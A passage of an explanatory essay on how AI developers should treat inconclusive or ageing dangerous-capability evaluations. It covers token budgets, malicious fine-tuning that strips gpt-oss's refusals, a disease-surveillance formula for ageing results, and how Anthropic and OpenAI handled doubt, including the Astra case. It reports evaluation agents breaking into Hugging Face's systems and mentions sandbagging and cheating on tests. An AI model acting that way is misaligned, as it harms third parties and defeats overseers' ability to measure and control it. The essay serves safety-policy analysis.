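A fixed cap has such a large effect because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each task with the time a skilled person would need, and found that the two rose roughly in proportion, though with a lot of scatter. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones most like a real attack. In one of AISI's simulations, *The Last Ones*, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a cap below 30 million tokens.

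The experiment compared budgets, not dates, so it doesn't directly show a result becoming outdated. But AISI notes that as tokens get cheaper, more people will be able to afford large budgets. An attacker who can pay for 2.5 million tokens per task today could pay for 50 million after a twentyfold fall in price, and would then be able to complete much longer tasks with the same weights. A well-funded attacker can already afford the larger budget, so for them a 2.5-million-token test understates what the model can do from the day the result comes out.

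Extra computing doesn't help with everything. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five tests outside cybersecurity and measured the average gain from going beyond the budgets that evaluators typically use:

| Test | Increase in token budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
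| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual budgets are already large. On HealthBench, the usual budget is tiny, but the models still gained almost nothing from a much larger one. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. If so, as computing gets cheaper, a negative result on cyberattacks should lose its value faster than one on laboratory biology, where checking a step can take days and require physical work.

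Plotting performance against computing budget can sometimes show that a larger budget wouldn't change the result. On *The Last Ones*, two of the five models levelled off before the budget cap. McFadyen and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview because it was already completing most of the steps. A curve that flattens far below the danger level is better evidence than a single low score, though a new tool or scaffold could still raise performance.

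### Earlier attempts to measure improvement after training

Researchers were trying to measure this kind of improvement well before AISI's experiment. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviewed *post-training enhancements*, which are techniques that improve a model after its initial training. It sorted them into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Some of these change the model's weights, while others change only how people use the model.

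Each technique improved scores on different tests, so Davidson and colleagues needed a common unit. They chose the amount of extra training computing that would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing *C* scores 60% on a test, and a new tool raises its score to 70%. If a model without the tool would need an amount *C*′ to score 70%, then

compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

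One of their examples is Toolformer, a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It outscored GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so Toolformer's compute-equivalent gain on those tests was more than 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computing as the original training.

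Most of the techniques in the review had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Many more organisations can afford to improve a frontier model than the very few that can afford to train one.

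The individual figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers and ran no experiments of their own. A gain of 20 on questions that suit a calculator doesn't make a model 20 times better in general. Some of the techniques no longer count as improvements, because developers now build step-by-step reasoning and web browsing into their models.

A developer with an old result needs to know how much more a fixed model can do with each month that passes. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate this rate from the 2023 data. Their estimates were very rough, and they concluded that the data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how well different enhancements combine, and on tests of dangerous capabilities in particular. AISI's work on budgets partly addresses this for one enhancement, but it doesn't give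 a monthly rate either.

Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers allow for the uncertainty with a "safety buffer", introducing protective measures at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous.

### Trying the modifications before release

A developer can also try to improve the model in the ways an attacker might, and test the result before release. OpenAI did this in August 2025 for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that other people could strengthen a released model's harmful capabilities, so the tests should cover the modifications they could feasibly make.

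Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used a method they call *malicious fine-tuning* in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could collect specialised data but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then fine-tuned the larger of the two models as this attacker might.

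The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its other abilities. For biology, they trained it to browse the web and answer specialist questions. They also trained it to find deliberate errors in laboratory protocols, because this was where it trailed human experts most. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

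OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with its o3 model, which it had judged to be below its High threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On SecureBio's external tests, the two models scored about the same on average. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and none completed a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field.

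This is a much better test than running the released model as it is. On one biology test, the released version scored zero only because it refused to answer. OpenAI's approach directly addresses fine-tuning by outsiders and partly covers new tools.

But OpenAI could only try methods known in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues say they may not have reached the model's maximum capability because their scaffolds were simple and their training data limited. Many of the model's failures in cybersecurity were mundane, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon, and better scaffolding might well fix some of them.

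They also found little benefit from extra computing. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model didn't improve its biology scores, and they estimated that it would need 367 tries per challenge to reach a 75% success rate on professional-level hacking challenges. AISI later saw large gains from extra computing in newer models. Both findings can be true because a model that keeps giving up can't make much use of a long run. A finding that extra computing doesn't help may hold only for the model and setup tested.

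### Putting a rate on the ageing

Even a rough model of ageing is better than treating an old result as though it were new. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is *reachable* today, meaning that somebody could bring about the harm with this model and the methods and money available. Let *h* be the chance that a danger which is out of reach at the start of a month comes within reach by the end of it. A month from now, the danger is reachable either because it already was, with probability *p*, or because it became so in the meantime, with probability (1 − *p*)*h*. With no new evidence, the estimate therefore moves

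from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*h*

and after *n* months it is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)ⁿ.

If *h* is 3% a month, *p* for the model that failed the sensitive test rises from 4.8% to 7.6% after one month and to about 21% after six, slightly above the 20% at which the developer started. The result is still informative, because without the test *p* would have risen to about 33% by then. But the developer has no more reason to feel reassured than it had before the test.

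A result from a weak test loses its effect sooner. In the earlier example, a test with a sensitivity of 20% lowered the estimate only from 20% to 16.7%. With *h* at 3%, the estimate returns to 20% in about six weeks.

| Monthly chance *h* | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | Time to return from 4.8% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 10% | 16% | 17 months |
| 3% | 13% | 21% | 34% | just under 6 months |
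| 10% | 31% | 49% | 73% | under 2 months |

The 3% is only an illustration, equivalent to a chance of about 31% over a year. The figure should be higher for a model that came close to the threshold, or one that many people are building tools for, and lower for one that failed the easiest step. A developer who can only narrow *h* to between 1% and 10% should say that the answer after six months is between 10% and 49%.

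### The same calculation in animal health

Veterinary authorities have a similar problem when they want to show that a country is free of a disease. They can't test every animal, the tests miss some cases, and an infection can arrive the day after a clean survey. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) sets out a method for combining evidence from different kinds of surveillance into one probability that the country is free of the disease, including a way to decide how much old evidence should count. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024), this is now the reference method.

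The analyst first estimates how likely surveillance would be to detect the infection if it were present. If surveillance finds nothing, the analyst uses Bayes' rule to lower the probability of infection, then raises it before the next period to allow for a new introduction. *Combining information from surveys of several species to estimate the probability of freedom from Echinococcus multilocularis*, which applies the method to a parasitic tapeworm in Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway, gives the raised probability as *p* + *h* − *ph*, where *p* is the last estimate and *h* is the probability of introduction. In that study, "introduction" also covers an infection that was already in the country at too low a level to detect and has since grown. This closely resembles the case of a model that could nearly do a task when testers last checked.

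*An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* (Watkins, Martin and colleagues, 2009) shows how this discounting works over many years in Australia's monitoring for polio, which relies on investigating cases of sudden paralysis in children. If one person in 100,000 were infected, the system would have about an 8% chance of detecting polio in any given month. If the chance that the country was free of polio started at 50%, five years of negative results would raise it to about 97%. Ten years would raise it to about 98%, and ten more would add nothing, because by then the risk of a new introduction cancels out the evidence from each month's negative result.

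Watkins and colleagues also calculated that if the monthly chance of introduction, *h*, and the monthly chance of detection, *s*, stay constant and *h* is smaller than *s*, the probability of infection just before each month's check levels off at *h*/*s*.

By the same calculation, a model's uneventful record in public use gives little reassurance. Suppose *h* is 3% and public use would expose a reachable danger in 10% of months. The estimate then climbs towards 30% and stays there, however long the model goes without incident. A monthly test with 80% sensitivity would bring the estimate below 4%, provided that each test had a fresh chance of catching what the last one missed.

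The veterinary method depends on some assumptions, and they don't all carry over equally well:

- *Every result so far is negative.* One confirmed case ends the calculation. The same goes for a model that clearly demonstrates the capability.
- *There are no false positives.* Vets follow up every positive until they have confirmed or dismissed it. AI testers would have to do likewise, checking that a successful model hadn't memorised the answer or cheated.
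- *The infection, if present, has reached some minimum level.* The choice of level matters enormously. When Watkins and colleagues looked for one infection per million people instead of one per 100,000, five years of clean results gave a probability of freedom of only about 57%. For AI, the corresponding choice is the capability threshold, so a vague threshold makes the whole estimate vague.
- *The analyst can put a number on the chance of introduction.* Watkins and colleagues had 30 years of records, with one detected import of polio and no outbreak. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a 2026 study of polio in Nigeria, assumes a chance centred on one in 1,000 a month, with a range from one in 5,000 to one in 500.

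The last assumption is the hardest to meet for AI. Even in animal health, Meletis and colleagues consider it almost impossible to estimate the chance of introduction from data, because too few comparable cases exist. They suggest the number may be better understood as a reasoned belief. AI developers have a far shorter record to reason from, and the methods and prices that determine *h* keep changing.

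A disease sometimes returns after a long absence. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants* records that sheep and goat plague reappeared in Georgia in March 2024, eight years after the previous outbreak.

There is one respect in which the formula may be too pessimistic about AI. An infection can reach almost any country eventually, so it makes sense for the estimate to keep rising towards 100%. But some models will never be able to do a given task, whatever tools people attach to them. If *c* is the probability that any method could ever make the danger reachable with these weights, and *h* applies only in that case, the estimate after *n* months is

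*c* − (*c* − *p*)(1 − *h*)ⁿ

If *c* is 40%, the estimate in the main example reaches about 11% after six months instead of 21%, and it never goes above 40%. A developer could use this version if it has good evidence for a value of *c*, such as a performance curve that stayed flat across many methods and budgets. Without such evidence, the simpler formula is more cautious.

### Why a demonstrated ability lasts

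A positive result on fixed weights doesn't lose its value in the same way. If *p* is 1, the formula leaves it at 1 whatever the value of *h*. A negative result loses value because it covers only the methods that testers tried, and people keep inventing others. A positive result needs just one method, which will keep working for anyone with the same weights, tools and computing budget.

That holds only if the success was real. A demonstrated ability may also become less harmful if the world changes, for example if hospitals fix the flaw that Heron exploited. Even then, Heron can still break into any hospital that hasn't fixed it.

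If testers missed a dangerous ability that the weights already contain, it stays there, and more people have a chance to find it as time passes.

A developer's options for dealing with either kind of danger depend on who holds the weights. If the model runs only on computers that the developer controls, the developer can retrain it, block certain requests, cut off particular users or shut it down. The developer can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's machine. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that open-weight models lack meaningful interventions after release, so they put more emphasis than in earlier OpenAI releases on whether gpt-oss added to existing dangers. They also note that a series of open releases could each add little and still end up at the High or Critical level.

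A developer cannot take back copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can train away its refusals, as OpenAI did in an experiment, and can keep using it after a safer version comes out. So can anyone who steals a closed model's weights. Eli and Joel therefore argue that a risk assessment for open, stolen or leaked weights should include the improvements people will make later. For these models, *h* has to cover every method that anyone invents for as long as copies survive.

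## What to assume when a danger cannot be ruled out

A developer with an inconclusive or out-of-date result usually can't wait for a better one before deciding how to protect the model, because its staff or customers may already be using it. The developer therefore needs a default rule for what to do while nobody knows whether the model has the dangerous capability.

### Three possible defaults

Suppose Heron finished six of the nine steps in an attack on a hospital network before the testers ran out of time. Its developer could:

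- treat Heron as dangerous until someone rules the capability out, with the same safeguards as if it had finished all nine steps;
- treat Heron as safe until someone shows the capability, with only ordinary safeguards; or
- estimate the probability that Heron has the capability, and add safeguards as that probability rises.

A developer can treat a model as dangerous without believing that it is. Heron's developer could think the full attack is probably beyond Heron and still block requests for help with one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a small-scale version of this default, which the company uses when monitoring its own research. If an automated monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an alert. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false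 alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Such a pause should cause little disruption, because the teams can investigate and then restart the work. Doubt about a dangerous capability, however, can last for years, and the safeguards would have to stay on throughout.

The best argument for treating a model as dangerous when tests can't rule the danger out is probably that it encourages better testing. A weak test leaves costly safeguards in place, so the developer has a reason to build a better one. If the developer may instead assume the model is safe until someone proves it dangerous, the developer benefits from careless testing, since a test that finds nothing clears the model for release. But the cautious default also tempts developers to declare a capability ruled out on weak evidence, such as Anthropic's staff survey about Opus 4.6.

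Waiting for proof makes sense when the harm would be small or easy to reverse, because a developer that tried to rule out every conceivable harm would never release anything. But developers don't set capability thresholds for small harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains its High and Critical thresholds, tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. One is that the harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Another is that the harm would be immediate or could not feasibly be undone. A developer that waits for proof of such a danger might not get it until the disaster has happened.

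Scaling precautions to the probability of danger makes the most use of the evidence. A model that failed the easiest step of an attack would get lighter precautions than one that failed only the last step. But someone has to estimate the probability, which depends heavily on how sensitive the test was. A developer that doesn't know the test's sensitivity can easily convince itself that the probability is low.

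### Anthropic's rule of 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, adopted the cautious default. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline that all of Anthropic's models had to meet at the time. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 had a deployment standard, which was meant to resist persistent attempts at misuse, and a security standard, which was meant to stop most non-state attackers from stealing the weights.

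To keep a notably more capable model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to show that it was unlikely to reach the threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The showing had four parts:

- *Threat models.* Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and most consequential routes to harm and wasn't leaving a substantial one untested.
- *Tests.* The results had to be strong evidence that the model lacked the skills. Anthropic also had to explain the results and check that they reflected the model's ability and not a fault in the test.
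- *Elicitation.* Researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker had to try, and fail, to get sufficiently useful results, using a version of the model without the safety training that might hide its ability.
- *Forecasting.* Anthropic had to estimate informally how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next full round of tests.

The forecast made some allowance for results going out of date, though Anthropic admitted that estimating these future effects was very difficult.

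If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would upgrade to ASL-3 and carry out a second assessment to confirm that the model didn't need ASL-4. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated that there might be a substantial period when models were not demonstrably close to the threshold but it still couldn't rule out the risk to its satisfaction.

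If the stronger safeguards weren't ready, the policy also let Anthropic use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance but were quicker to set up, such as blocking some answers, sending requests in a risky field to a less capable model, or making its monitoring more sensitive. If those weren't enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a less capable one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would not train another model of comparable or greater ability until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harshest of these steps only rarely.

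Anthropic used the rule almost immediately, releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025 and calling the step precautionary and provisional. It had clearly ruled out the weapons threshold for every earlier model, but Opus 4 had improved enough in the relevant subjects that it could no longer do so. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, and it did rule out the need for ASL-4. The new deployment measures targeted a narrow set of requests related to these weapons, so most customers had little reason to notice them.

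The decision shows that a company can follow the cautious default and still release its product. But the conditions were favourable, because the safeguards were ready and fairly narrow. Version 2.2 had also relaxed the security standard eight days before the release, by excluding sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat involves large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, and that such access is more likely to come from a universal jailbreak (one technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests) than from theft. The argument is reasonable, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it. Any rule that requires fixed safeguards when a danger is in doubt will create pressure to adjust those safeguards.

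The rule was also easier to follow at lower thresholds than at higher ones. If Anthropic had been unable to rule out the next weapons threshold for Opus 4, it would have had to treat the model as needing ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet specified. The AI research threshold that it had trouble ruling out for Opus 4.6 was less demanding. It required ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how Anthropic had kept the risks from misaligned models acceptable. Anthropic could write that case without settling whether the model had crossed the threshold, as it roughly did in its sabotage report.

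### What version 3 kept

Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, and had revised it four more times by 8 July, when version 3.4 took effect. It no longer promises to act as though a model has passed the threshold when evaluations can't rule that out. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

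An inconclusive result now has different consequences for different hazards. For help with known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as the ASL-3 ones it adopted as a precaution for Opus 4, so doubt about a new model's ability makes no difference. The threshold for dangerous misalignment covers systems that could *plausibly* carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, so doubt can be enough to meet it. Anthropic recommends that a developer start with a fairly simple argument for safety when the risk is merely plausible, and add monitoring, restrictions and other evidence as the risk gets harder to rule out.

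For automated AI research, Anthropic's commitments now mostly depend on showing that the threshold has been met, rather than on failing to rule it out. The threshold is met "if we determine" that models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. Anthropic's strongest commitment to delay development applies if it has, or is about to have, a model past this threshold *and* has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. A separate commitment to delay applies if all the relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic's protections fall short of theirs. Under version 3.4, doubt about the model or the competitors can therefore keep these commitments from taking effect, whereas doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards under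 version 2.2. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has also said that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but this is much weaker than a rule requiring it to pause.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is what it calls a collective action problem. The old policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did, but the risk to society depends on every developer. If one developer paused to build protections while others continued with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused could lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also thought that fixed lists of controls for future capabilities had proved too rigid, and that it couldn't specify in detail beforehand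 which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report can't give a plain yes or no on the danger from misalignment, so it breaks the danger into claims and grades each in words. It calls severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice "very unlikely", and says the safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. This is more informative than a bare verdict that the risk is low, because it separates the chance of the danger from the chance that the safeguards work. But "very unlikely" could mean one in 20 or one in 10,000, which would justify very different precautions.

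The new policy may already be having its own effects. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, relays a Financial Times report from November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

### OpenAI's three outcomes

OpenAI's framework has no rule like Anthropic's old one. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance, and its Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. According to OpenAI, the group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as work with expert red teams or a laboratory study. None of these outcomes is called "cannot rule out". If the automated scores stay below the pass marks, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action.

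The framework doesn't set a general rule for what to assume during a deep dive, but it says OpenAI will start work on safeguards if a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. For sandbagging, the framework suggests either finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or using a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

Once OpenAI decides that a model has crossed a threshold, the burden of proof shifts to the developer. The advisory group recommends release only if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, complains that this wording is so vague that it would fit any level of dangerous capability. The complaint is fair, because putting the burden on the developer achieves little if nobody can say what would satisfy it.

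OpenAI has been more cautious than the text requires. In July 2025 it classified ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it described the classification as a precaution. It did the same for cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

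These decisions look much like Anthropic's decision on Opus 4. But Anthropic had promised in advance to take that step, whereas OpenAI's framework only allowed it, by leaving room for "holistic judgment". An outsider in 2025 could have predicted how Anthropic would treat a model whose dangers it could not rule out, but would have had to guess from past decisions what OpenAI would do. OpenAI could also stop taking such precautions without changing its policy.

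### The Astra case

In August 2026 OpenAI faced the same kind of doubt about its highest threshold, Critical. Under the framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

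OpenAI was already dealing with a related problem. In July, agents it was running in a cyber evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, a model still in development, was not involved, but the two problems overlapped, so it is hard to tell which precautions came from the doubt about Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
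| July | After the Hugging Face incident, it paused frontier models in its research clusters if the runs could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. |
| 7 August | It announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. |
| 18 August | It disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good attempts) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. |
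| 28 August | It restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements. |
| 1 September | It designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. |
| 3 September | It began rolling Astra out, first to a limited group of organisations. |

OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the evening of 6 August, from a few days of preliminary tests and expert assessments, and published it the next day (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Along with the pause, it tightened network and tool access, strengthened protection of the weights and started monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training. As of 18 August, some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements and continued, while a "significant number" of other Astra jobs remained paused.

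OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, not the Astra finding, although the pause included some of Astra's training. The doubt about Astra led to other measures, such as the requirement to monitor every use of the model with tools.

By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control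 from an ordinary account.

That evidence is impressive, but it doesn't literally show exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems, so the final classification still involved judgement, though it was probably correct. The doubt lasted 25 days, and much of the protective work was already under way when OpenAI settled it. If OpenAI had waited for proof, that work would not have started until 1 September.

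It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own framework. For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On a narrow reading, this applied only from 1 September, when OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical. By then OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient, so it did not have to halt. But on that reading the requirement hardly restrains developers, because they can keep building a model while unsure whether it is Critical and classify it only when the safeguards are ready.

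On a cautious reading, the instruction applied from 7 August, because OpenAI couldn't show that Astra was below the threshold. On that reading, OpenAI did not fully comply, because some of Astra's development continued. OpenAI could reply that the instruction only requires it to *specify* the safeguards, and that it did so by listing controls on 7 August. That reply seems strained, because the framework sets out its High standard in an appendix with examples of safeguards, ways to test them and required security practices, and none of the August or September announcements contains a comparable general standard for Critical.

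OpenAI had also written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but apparently it didn't. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of how it managed severe risks when it published a separate document on legal compliance in May 2026. On 18 August it said the framework would evolve, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported as a rewrite. Two weeks later, the Astra designation still relied on the old edition, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* links to.

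OpenAI's response was closer to scaling its precautions than to a halt. It sorted jobs by how well they met the new controls, paused those that didn't meet them, and held back its largest run the longest. This may well have been better than stopping everything, since OpenAI could move safety research to the secure environments first, but it was not what the framework had led readers to expect.

OpenAI has since made the burden of proof more explicit. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Under this process, a model whose safety remains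 in doubt should not advance to the next stage, though how strict the process is will depend on what the reviewers accept.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

A developer that wants to scale its precautions can compare what a safeguard costs with the harm it should prevent. Let *p* be the probability that the harm happens within a year if the developer does nothing, *L* the loss if it happens, *e* the share of the expected loss that the safeguard would prevent, and *C* the yearly cost of the safeguard. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the total is *pL*(1 − *e*) + *C*. The safeguard pays if the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

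*p* × *L* × *e* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the harm occurs within a year, which requires both that the model has the capability and that somebody uses it successfully. Let *k* be the probability that the model has the capability, and *q* the probability that the harm follows within a year if the model has it. Then *p* = *kq*.

As an illustration, assume that *L* is $200 billion (a low reading of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions of dollars"), that *q* is 1%, and that monitoring would prevent half the expected loss. If the model certainly had the capability (*k* = 100%), monitoring would save 0.01 × $200 billion × 0.5, or $1 billion a year on average. Each percentage point of *k* therefore adds $10 million a year to the expected saving.

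For the cost, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it watches. A developer spending $500 million a year on that activity would pay $100 million for monitoring, so monitoring would pay if *k* were above 10%. Other safeguards have different break-even points:

| Invented safeguard | Yearly cost | Share of loss prevented | Pays if *k* is above |
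|---|---|---|---|
| Block the most obviously dangerous requests | $5 million | 30% | 0.8% |
| Monitor all use | $100 million | 50% | 10% |
| Withhold the model for a year | $1 billion | 100% | 50% |

In the earlier examples, a model that failed a sensitive test had a 4.8% chance of having the capability, which would justify blocking but not monitoring. A model that failed a weak test had a 16.7% chance, which would justify both. Even after a sensitive test, monitoring can become justified as the result ages. If the chance of danger grows by about 3 percentage points a month, as in the example of ageing, *k* rises from 4.8% to 10% in just under two months. The developer should then start monitoring, even though nobody has learned anything new about the model.

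Each row of the table assumes that no other safeguard is in place. If the developer is already monitoring, withholding the model prevents only the half of the loss that monitoring doesn't, at an extra cost of $900 million, so it pays only if *k* is above 90%. This is why it usually makes sense to add the cheaper safeguards first.

The other defaults are special cases of this calculation. Treating the model as dangerous means setting *k* to 100%, and treating it as safe means setting *k* to zero. In the monitoring example, a false alarm wastes $100 million a year, while a missed danger costs a net $900 million. A developer that had to pick one extreme should therefore assume danger unless the model was at least nine times as likely to be safe as dangerous.

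*q* is the least reliable input to this calculation, because nobody has good data on it for disasters that have never happened. If *q* were 0.1% instead of 1%, monitoring would be worth $100 million at most, so it would break even only if the capability were certain. If *q* were 10%, monitoring would break even at a *k* of 1%. A developer that relies on a low value of *q* should publish it, because that guess may affect the decision more than the capability test does.

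*e* is also hard to estimate. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate isn't the share of harm prevented, because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once in ten tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated attempts give other safeguards more chances to catch the attacker, so *e* has to describe the whole system over a whole campaign.

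Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, *e* falls to about zero for nearly all safeguards. So the developer has to do the calculation before release, using the highest value *k* is likely to reach.

A developer's answer may also differ from society's. Suppose it expects to bear only 5% of the loss, through lawsuits and lost business. Its own *L* is then $10 billion, and monitoring saves it at most $50 million a year but costs $100 million. The developer would lose money on monitoring even if the danger were certain, although society would save far more than the monitoring cost. This is a good reason to set the default in a public commitment or a law, rather than let each company decide based on its own costs and benefits.

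### Objections about users, evidence and competitors

Precautions against an attack that the model may not be capable of can hinder a lot of legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended. They might slow or stop defensive security work, long-running tasks, and even work that doesn't seem related to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but in software that connects to the model directly, the task stops.

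Safeguards can themselves create a security risk. If they stop a hospital's engineers from using Astra to find a flaw, the flaw stays open to criminals with another tool. *C* should include that harm. A developer that counts only its computing bill will overestimate how many safeguards are worthwhile.

The usual response is to narrow the safeguard rather than remove it. Opus 4's extra protections targeted one family of weapons. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would choose the interim measure that changed least for customers when several were safe enough. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, and then to widen access for defenders. If the vetting works, restricting access to vetted users lowers *C* without lowering *e* much. Some of *C* remains, because a small organisation that nobody has vetted must wait longer than a large one.

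A restriction is also hard to justify publicly when nobody has shown that the danger exists. Users see their requests blocked, but the only evidence is the company's statement that it can't rule the danger out. OpenAI published no test scores for Astra on 7 August, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the precaution was sensible, excessive, or a way to advertise the model's power.

A developer can answer some of this by keeping the claim separate from the precaution. Anthropic said only that it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 was past the threshold, so a later finding that the model was below it wouldn't have made the statement false. It also helps to publish the evidence quickly, as OpenAI partly did within four weeks, and to say what result would end the precaution. In some cases, publishing the details would help attackers, but an independent reviewer with access to the full evidence could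 say whether the doubt was genuine.

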